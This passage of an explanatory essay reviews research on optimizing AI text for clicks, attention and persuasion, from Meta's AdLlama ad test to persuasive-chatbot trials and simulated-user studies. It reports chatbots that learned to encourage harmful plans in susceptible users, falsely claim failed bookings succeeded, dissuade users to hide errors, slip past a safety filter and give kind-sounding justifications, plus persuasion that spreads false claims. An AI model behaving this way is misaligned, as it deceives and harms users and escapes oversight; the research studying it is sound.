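Meta tested AdLlama from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best of the imitation models, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. The click rate was roughly 3.1% with the imitation model and 3.3% with AdLlama, a relative gain of 6.7%. The uncertainty range for that gain is about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Dividing all clicks by all views gives a larger gain, from 3.04% to 3.44%.

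Jiang and colleagues found no change in how many advertisements people created or how often Facebook showed them. But advertisers with AdLlama made 19.9 variations on average, compared with 16.8 for the others. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The extra variations may also explain some of the gain in clicks. The delivery system picks the best performer among an advertiser's variations, so having more of them should raise clicks even if each is no better than before. The experiment measures this effect together with any improvement in the variations themselves.

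The comparison was with another language model, so the result doesn't show how AdLlama's text compares with what advertisers write by themselves.

### What a click leaves out

Meta's researchers say they use the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are the real goal but too rare to give a clear signal. They call the 6.7% gain in click rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That follows only if the people the new text attracts buy about as often as those who clicked before. If 10% of those who clicked used to buy something, a fall to 9.4% would cancel the gain. Vaguer text could easily cause such a fall, because some people would click just to find out what was on offer. The study doesn't report purchases, so we can't tell from it whether advertisers' returns improved.

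The click rate counts a customer who buys a coat and then regrets it or sends it back the same as one who wears the coat for ten years. About 97 of every 100 views end without a click, and the rate doesn't distinguish viewers who were indifferent from those who found the advertisement irritating.

The reward also has no term for accuracy. If texts that promise "results in days" draw more clicks, the reward model will score such promises highly whether or not they are true. Advertisers provide a real safeguard, because they know their products and have to select a variation before it runs, so they can remove false claims. But careless or dishonest advertisers also gain from the clicks that the model is trained to increase.

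Jiang and colleagues suggest that later versions should also consider creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone and the variety of advertisements on the platform. They propose weighting clicks by how likely advertisers are to choose a text. These changes would serve advertisers and Meta better, and a more varied feed might please users, but none of them addresses whether the advertisements' claims are true.

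The method doesn't depend on clicks. The same paper suggests using it for teaching materials, with students' test scores among the rewards. Test scores are also a proxy, and a model could learn to teach to the test, but they reflect the purpose of a lesson much more closely than clicks reflect the purpose of a purchase.

### Headlines and clickbait

News publishers were testing different wordings on readers long before language models wrote any. The American site Upworthy routinely showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues published an analysis of about 105,000 of these headlines, which found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Upworthy's tests have the same form as Meta's pairs of advertisements. A model trained on them would probably learn to favour negative words, even if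 nobody at the publisher wanted gloomier news.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, trained a model to write sensational headlines. They had no labels for sensationalism, so they built a scorer to distinguish headlines written by a summarization program from online headlines whose stories had drawn many comments. Using the score as a reward and maximizing it produced unnatural phrases, so they developed a method that adjusts the balance between maximizing the reward and imitating real headlines during training. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

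It isn't surprising that the plain reward failed. The scorer's two groups of headlines differed both in how much discussion they drew and in whether a program had written them, and either difference would have helped the scorer tell them apart. A headline could therefore score highly even if nobody would want to read it.

More recent work tries to keep headlines interesting without deceiving readers. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) starts from the premise that good and bad headlines use many of the same devices but differ in how they use them, and rejects the usual division into clickbait and everything else. For example, two headlines could use curiosity to promote a story about a council closing a swimming pool to save money. "You won't believe what is happening to your pool" withholds the subject. "Why the council is closing the Elm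 Street pool" also raises a question, but readers know what they will get if they click.

The paper provides a rubric for separating the two uses of each device. Learned signals based on this distinction steer a language model as it rewrites a headline, so the model doesn't need retraining. An editor can control both the kind and the degree of appeal.

This approach, like the proposal to reward hearts only for helpful replies, depends on who defines quality. A grader using a rubric can catch a headline that exaggerates its story by comparing the two. The rubric is less useful for detecting that a publisher has begun to choose stories that suit exciting headlines.

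### Generated content in ordinary feeds

Anyone can produce content that spreads without retraining a generator, by posting many generated images and making more of whatever people share.

In a 2024 study, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined more than a hundred Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Spammers or scammers ran many of the pages. One of the images was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Facebook's feed was recommending such images to people who didn't follow the pages, and some commenters plainly took them for real photographs. Because the researchers sought out pages that posted these images, their study doesn't show what share of a typical feed the images made up.

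Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, tried to estimate that share for YouTube in 2025. It opened a new account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube served, about a fifth, were AI-generated. One new account is a small sample, and established users may see a much smaller share because YouTube knows their habits. Neither figure measures whether viewers were glad to have watched.

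### Sora's feed

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed made up entirely of generated video. Fortune (2025) reported fears that a flood of such clips would crowd out human creativity. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *Sora 2*, a blog post about his company's launch, that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed", meaning one that reinforcement learning had tuned to hold attention.

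OpenAI's Sora app opened by invitation in the United States and Canada on 30 September. Users typed a description to get a short video with sound, could insert themselves or consenting friends, and could remix other people's videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says of the feed's ranking, "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed". The app favoured people the user knew and videos the user was most likely to take as inspiration for a new one. OpenAI also said it would periodically ask users about their well-being and let them instruct the recommender in ordinary language.

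OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals the ranker could use, including views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, the author's follower count and, unless the user objected, the user's ChatGPT history. Other platforms' ranking formulas use most of the same signals. Unlike those platforms, OpenAI wanted to use them to predict whether a person would enjoy a video and "riff off" it.

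Remixing a video takes more effort than scrolling for another minute, so a remix is probably better evidence that somebody cared about the video. But remixing is still a behaviour, and optimizing for it would favour whatever is easy to copy. A joke with a slot for the user's own face would do much better than a short film that viewers admired but had nothing to add to. OpenAI did say it might remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait.

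In *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of OpenAI's investors, the team that built the app said that nearly all early users made a video on their first day and 70% made one when they returned, so people were evidently not just watching. But these users had been invited to try a new app, and the figures don't show how many returned or whether they were better off for using it.

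Altman had proposed a demanding test for that last question: most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. He said that otherwise OpenAI would make significant changes, and that it would close the service if those changes failed. In the same post, he wrote that if a user "truly" wanted to scroll through gloomy videos and be angry, Sora would help with that. The two promises can conflict, because users may ask for videos that they regret watching six months later.

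Sora closed on 26 April 2026, a little under seven months after it opened. According to the summary of Constantin (2026), OpenAI closed it because it used too much computing power, although the article's headline, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, suggests that the reason was addictiveness. Altman got "addicted" to TikTok, which he was studying for Sora and once scrolled through for three hours on a Saturday. *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, in The Information, likewise says that Sora was one of several "side projects" OpenAI cut that had strained its servers. The closure is therefore not evidence of whether Sora passed Altman's test. By October 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back in some form.

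### Meta's Vibes

Meta had launched its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app a few days before Sora. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes the feed as a way to find "creative inspiration", remix other people's videos and post the results to Instagram and Facebook. It says the feed would become more personalized over time, but not whether the personalization would aim to increase viewing time, remixes, shares or something else.

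In February 2026, Meta confirmed that it was testing Vibes as a separate app and cited "strong early traction", according to TechBriefly's *Meta confirms standalone Vibes app to compete with OpenAI Sora* (2026). Meta said that people were increasingly creating, discovering and sharing videos with friends, but gave no numbers. A separate app isn't strong evidence of demand, because Meta had announced twelve new apps in 2026 by the start of December (Hutchinson, *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026*, 2026).

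Meta's Vibes outlasted Sora. In June 2026 Meta's help pages still had instructions for posting to it, though the app and website weren't available everywhere. According to those pages, posts can only be AI-generated videos, so users must animate a still image before sharing it. Vibes' status in December is unconfirmed.

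## Persuasion experiments that reward changed minds

Meta trained its advertising model on clicks, but some messages succeed only if they change readers' minds. A health service gains little from a page about vaccines if readers enjoy it, share it and still refuse the vaccine. Persuasion is therefore a third possible target for a reward model, besides approval and attention, because a reader can dislike a message, tell nobody about it and still be persuaded by it.

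Researchers can't observe an opinion directly, so they ask about it. In the usual design, people rate a policy from 0 to 100. Some then talk to a chatbot that argues for the policy, the rest talk to one about something unrelated, and everyone rates the policy again. The measure of success is

persuasive effect = average rating after persuasion − average rating after the unrelated chat

The comparison group is necessary because people's answers can change between the two ratings even if nobody tries to persuade them. If the two groups end up with average ratings of 60 and 50, the effect is 10 points. This figure does not show how many people changed sides, because everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people may have moved by 50.

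### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in three experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited 42,357 British adults through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Some took part more than once, so the reported participant count is 76,977.

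The researchers gave each participant one of 707 policy positions, balanced between left and right. One position was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. Participants rated how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. Their score was the average of the three answers, with the second reversed.

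Participants then exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 language models, from a tiny model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The model argued for the position without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers explained this afterwards. People in the control group talked to GPT-4o about harmless subjects such as cats or printed books.

A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word text by the same model moved them by 6.9.

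### A reward model for persuasion

After the first experiment, the researchers used 56,283 of its conversations to train a reward model. The model predicted from a partial conversation how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. In the later experiments, the researchers used best-of-N sampling: they generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and chose the one the reward model scored highest. Chai had used the same method to keep users writing. Other researchers have used simulated voters instead of real people to train models that write election messages.

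The table compares this reward model with the other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Reward model, with open Llama models | +2.32 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.63 |
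| Personalization | +0.43 |
| Training Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (possibly chance) |

The reward model raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by nearly a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. With it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, persuaded people at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models write replies that are more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. If 12 scores follow a bell curve, the best will typically be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so halving the spread halves the gain.

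Personalization mattered less than people who fear "microtargeting" might expect. The researchers gave models each participant's opinion and reasons, and in some experiments also details such as age and party. No version of personalization added more than one point.

The largest gain came from OpenAI's own training of GPT-4o between two releases, though nothing in the study suggests OpenAI was aiming for persuasion. The newer release was dated 27 March 2025, so it was probably GG, one of the ChatGPT versions that Altman called too sycophantic. We can't tell from the study whether the same part of OpenAI's training made the model both flattering and persuasive.

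### More claims and more errors

Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The researchers had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually lowered that share:

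- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the August 2024 version.
- The instruction to rely on facts lowered the March version's accuracy from 78% to 62%.
- The reward model cost the Llama models 2.2 percentage points.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. The persuasive effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the position at first. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. Multiplying these averages gives roughly seven false claims and sixteen true ones per conversation, up from one and five, and a participant would have had no easy way to tell them apart.

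The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, rather than the reason people change their minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Telling a Llama model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The models trained to imitate persuasive conversations provide better evidence, since they became 4.9 points more accurate without becoming less persuasive. A developer can therefore improve accuracy without reducing persuasiveness, but a reward based only on attitude change does not encourage this.

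Audiences don't reliably penalize errors either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People's feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Approval ratings collected after these conversations would therefore have done little to discourage false claims.

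### Votes, signatures and donations

A policy rating is also a proxy, because campaigners usually want people to do something. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues measured something closer to a vote in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it isn't clear that a real campaign could repeat the result.

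*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive emails. Compared with a chat on a neutral subject, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

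The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. The fact-based strategy was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at winning signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

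Sets of fifteen and eight comparisons are too small to rule out a moderate link. The eight strategies also differed by only 7.5 points in signatures, so there was little variation to predict from attitudes. Even so, a reward model trained on attitudes could easily lead a developer to choose the wrong version for a petition drive.

In one experiment from the contest between AI and human persuaders, participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI model or a professional fundraiser, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence. In other experiments, AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than world-class debaters did. The AI's advantage disappeared against coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a human's typing speed and message length.

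Most of the change in opinion then faded. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

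A reward model trained on answers given minutes after a conversation can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a temporary one. The short-term feedback behind OpenAI's April update had the same weakness.

### The attention problem

All these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention first. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, a 2025 essay by Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the studies above, argues that research has concentrated too much on the effect per person. The total effect of a message is closer to

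number of people who take it in × average change per person

Suppose a million people could see either of two messages. The first shifts the opinions of people who finish it by 10 points on average, but only 1% finish it, for a total of 100,000 points. The second shifts opinions by only 1 point, but 20% finish it, for a total of 200,000. A laboratory that pays everyone to finish would choose the first.

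Commercial testing points to the same conclusion. In an interview for Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?*, Lubin, who designs such tests, described measuring both how long people spent with an advertisement and how much it persuaded them. Lubin said the overall winners were "neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive".

Participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee. They stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up for a study and written down their views on the issue, which few people do before talking to a chatbot.

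*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and paid American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever a conversation naturally allowed it. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended the study with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

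| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support if put to a vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and the one-point change in votes could easily be due to chance. There were few opportunities for persuasion, since the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics about the economy partway through.

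Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found. They estimate that the effect on people who received an argument was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention, typically about 54 words long, is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation.

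The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still twice the effect of the covert treatment on those who received it.

The experiment does not rule out larger effects from a determined company, because the researchers gave their chatbot deliberately restrained instructions and did not train it for persuasion. But they also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Their main conclusion, that laboratory results overstate a chatbot's influence in everyday use, seems well supported for covert persuasion on a single issue.

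### Do persuasive messages please or spread?

In the same experiment, even restrained persuasion made the chatbot slightly less appealing. People in the covert group were more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it or to recommend it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. They did not measurably reduce their use during the study, when they were being paid.

Velez and colleagues also took the opening messages of 437 conversations and generated two replies to each, one covertly persuasive and one openly persuasive. A publicly available preference model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Ordinary preference training may therefore discourage a chatbot from lecturing people who asked about something else, but it gives less protection against a bias that users don't notice.

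However, people don't mind persuasion in general. In the fundraising test, participants rated the AI as more enjoyable and empathetic than the professionals, and it raised more money. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, found a similar pattern among people given quizzes as an incentive to follow their assigned creators. Those who found the creators more interesting and trustworthy changed their political views more. They gave these ratings after watching, so they may have come to like the creators because they agreed with them, as well as the reverse. The pattern was similar but less certain when the researchers used ratings predicted from what they knew about participants beforehand.

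Evidence about spread is scarcer, and it shows that a post can attract more activity while losing support. In *Social Media Comments*, Donati and Song (2026) showed posts from Color of Change, an American racial justice organization, to about a million Facebook users. The posts had either no visible comments or two real ones that were supportive, opposing or mixed. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised total reactions, comments and shares by about 45% and clicks through to the organization's website by 15%.

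In a parallel experiment, about 5,000 paid participants saw the same material. Those who saw opposing comments viewed the organization less favourably and donated 7.5% less. A ranker trained on engagement would count the arguments under the post as a success, although they reduced support for the organization. For the people who wrote the opposing comments, the arguments both drew attention and persuaded readers. Clicks and donations were measured in different groups, so the results don't show that the people who clicked were the ones who became less generous.

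### Correcting false beliefs and giving health advice

Persuasion can also leave people with more accurate beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of open conversation in their own study.

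In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford recounts an interview in which Pennycook said that people usually like having a chatbot correct them and find its information useful. Approval, persuasion and accuracy go together in this case, which is some evidence against treating every persuasive system as manipulative.

Language models can persuade people to abandon conspiracy theories, but a 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that they could also persuade people to believe them. A change in belief doesn't show whether someone moved toward the truth or away from it, so an experimenter has to check the model's claims separately.

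Evidence on health advice is less direct. In a 2023 study, Elise Karinshak and colleagues had people compare pro-vaccination COVID-19 messages written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Participants judged the GPT-3 messages more effective, but people preferred messages that were not labelled as AI-written. The study did not measure whether anybody got vaccinated. Hackenburg and colleagues say their own results, based on petitions and small donations, may not extend to weightier decisions such as vaccination.

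## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of paid participants to train and test their persuasive chatbots. A cheaper approach is to have a language model play the user, customer or voter. Researchers give it a description of a person, show it a text and ask for a rating or a choice. Another model then learns from thousands of these reactions. Researchers can also run experiments that would be unethical with real people, such as rewarding a chatbot for replies that please someone with a gambling addiction.

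These experiments can show what a model learns from an audience that reacts in a certain way. Several studies from 2026 provide some of the separate evidence needed to tell whether real people react that way.

### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to please simulated users in four settings:

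- In therapy talk, the user describes a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft, and wants approval.
- In booking, the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The chatbot's booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the error.
- In risky advice, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- In politics, the user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

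Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 played the chatbot, and in three of the settings it also rated the replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. For risky advice, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the user because Llama wasn't realistic enough.

The researchers gave the top-rated sixteenth of conversations a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They relied on ratings because the models were very bad at giving thumbs sparingly when asked directly. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. It doesn't need two replies to the same message, so it suits the scattered feedback that real users give. The researchers repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

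Llama had already undergone safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, except in some of the risky-advice conversations. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings. When a simulated user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan "clever" and advised her to closely monitor the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking conversations, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. It left out the dangers when giving risky advice, and agreed with users about politics however extreme their views.

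The researchers built part of this outcome into the simulated users. In the therapy conversations, users gave high ratings to replies that supported a harmful wish. In the conversations about risky advice, anyone who took the risk had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more generously, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The booking tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to discover that it could talk people out of the purchase. The experiment therefore shows that if users reward harmful replies, a simple training method can find such replies quickly, even in a model with safety training, but it doesn't measure how often real users reward them.

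### Singling out susceptible users

Many people with a drinking problem wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, similar to the notes some commercial chatbots keep. Users whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while the others, who were independent, did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

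A calculation shows why a rare group can matter so much. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging the plan then raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot can't tell which ones, it gets the highest average rating by behaving well with everybody.

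Now suppose 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others mention that they always follow the chatbot's advice. Out of 10,000 users, 180 susceptible users and 98 others will mention it. A user who mentions it therefore has a 180/278, or 65%, chance of being susceptible. Encouragement is now the better strategy only with these 278 people.

The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variation, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles hinted at gullibility. The researchers suggest that a hint of gullibility may make the model more careful at first. In another variation, all the users looked identical at first, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which ones were susceptible. When half of the users were susceptible, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20%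 with the others.

The labelling rule may have made it easier to learn from the 2% of users who were susceptible. Suppose the researchers rank 1,600 conversations together and give a thumbs-up to the top sixteenth, or 100 conversations. Susceptible users account for 32 of the 1,600. If encouragement earns the highest ratings, those 32 conversations could supply almost a third of the thumbs-ups. Real users' thumbs-ups would be less concentrated, because many contented users also give them. But 2% of a large company's users is still many people, so there would be plenty of examples.

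### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. The first, mixing in public datasets of safe and unsafe replies, did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training, using several sets of instructions. This often helped, but no version solved the problem. In therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. The researchers concluded that it had learned from borderline cases that the filter did not flag. If replies that sympathize slightly more with the urge to steal always get better ratings, the chatbot can learn to sympathize more than any reply in its training data.

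In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by raising concerns about the weather. The filter let much of this through, although the researchers had told it to treat hiding an error from the user as deceptive. Users will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist, but they may never learn that the chatbot discouraged them from booking to hide an error.

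Standard tests would have given little warning of the harmful behaviour. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. This is probably because the tests use tasks like answering quiz questions and giving feedback on poems, which don't include the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's test scores without making it much safer for susceptible users.

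The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified encouraging a susceptible user by citing that person's well-being. The researchers had not trained it on written reasoning, so the training had affected its justifications as well as its replies. Someone who checked only whether the stated motive was kind would have missed the problem.

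### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience instead of private conversations. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

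For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people in turn, commenting on both versions as each person and then choosing one. The people's short biographies came from an existing dataset, and some described film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the audience's choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 2, followed by training on the winners. In their own method, text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each person said about the two versions. These comments contain more information than votes because they can explain why a version lost, for example that a pitch was too vague about battery life.

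The table shows the results with text feedback. A separate model, GPT-4o, judged how many sales texts contained misleading claims and how many texts in the other two tasks contained numbers that were not in the source.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
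| Campaigns, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaigns, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| News posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| News posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language in campaign statements also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% with Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% with Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became more common too, but stayed below 2%.

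### Reading the headline figures

According to the paper's summary, "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation". Both figures describe Qwen's news posts.

The 7.5% figure is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above an even 50%. The simulated audience chose its post 57.5% of the time and the untrained model's post 42.5%. This does not mean that posts got 7.5% more likes, because every simulated reader had to like exactly one of the two. The sales task had the same design, so no customer could decline to buy. These results show which text wins a forced choice, but not whether better texts would increase total likes or sales.

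The 188.6% is a relative increase from a low starting point:

(4.79 − 1.66) / 1.66 = 1.886

In absolute terms, the share rose by 3.13 percentage points, from about 17 flagged posts to 49 on the 1,024 test articles. This difference is too large for the choice of articles to explain, and a newsroom would rightly worry about it, but about 95% of the posts still had no invented numbers.

"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what GPT-4o flagged, which was any number or quantity not explicitly in the source. In one example, an article on a bombing said that at least 78 people had died, and the trained model wrote 80, which could mislead a reader. But this criterion would also count a correct statistic from elsewhere and miss a false statement without a number.

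By contrast, Llama's share of flagged posts fell by 15% with rejection fine-tuning and by 29% with text feedback, even though its win rate improved with both. After text feedback, the two models' shares were fairly close, at 4.8% and 5.5%. Perhaps this audience liked posts with a certain density of figures, and training moved one model up towards it and the other down. El and Zou didn't test that explanation, but Llama's result shows that a model can win more readers without inventing more numbers.

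Some other headline pairs combine results from different runs. The summary pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The gain came from Llama with text feedback, while both increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. In sales, Qwen's largest rise in misleading claims was from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance, and its win rate barely improved.

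### Human buyers and a second audience

El and Zou checked one result with real people. They took 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and asked participants which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation.

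This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to GPT-4o-mini. The margin of error is probably wider than the paper calculates, because the 925 choices came from only 38 people and 49 products and were not really independent. Matching averages also don't show that people and the simulated audience preferred the same pitches. Participants spent no money, and El and Zou did not check whether pitches won because of misleading claims. They also did not test the news posts on people, although Qwen's accuracy fell most in those posts. They note that real readers might know enough to penalize an invented fact.

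They also repeated the whole experiment with a different simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training raised win rates by as much as before or more. Populism and misleading sales claims again increased on average, by 19% and 18% in relative terms. But invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Invented numbers in Qwen's news posts rose by 77% with text feedback and fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning.

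The models therefore became more competitive in front of both audiences, but much of the harm depended on who was choosing. This fits the persuasion trials with real people, where some training changes made chatbots more persuasive and less accurate but others did not.

### Posts that spread through a network

The audiences above judge texts individually and don't pass them on. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for how far its text spread. Of the experiments in this section, theirs comes closest to optimizing virality itself.

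Their audience is a set of rules instead of a language model. Every user in the network has an opinion on a topic between 0 and 1, and every post gets a score on the same scale. A user who sees a post engages with it if

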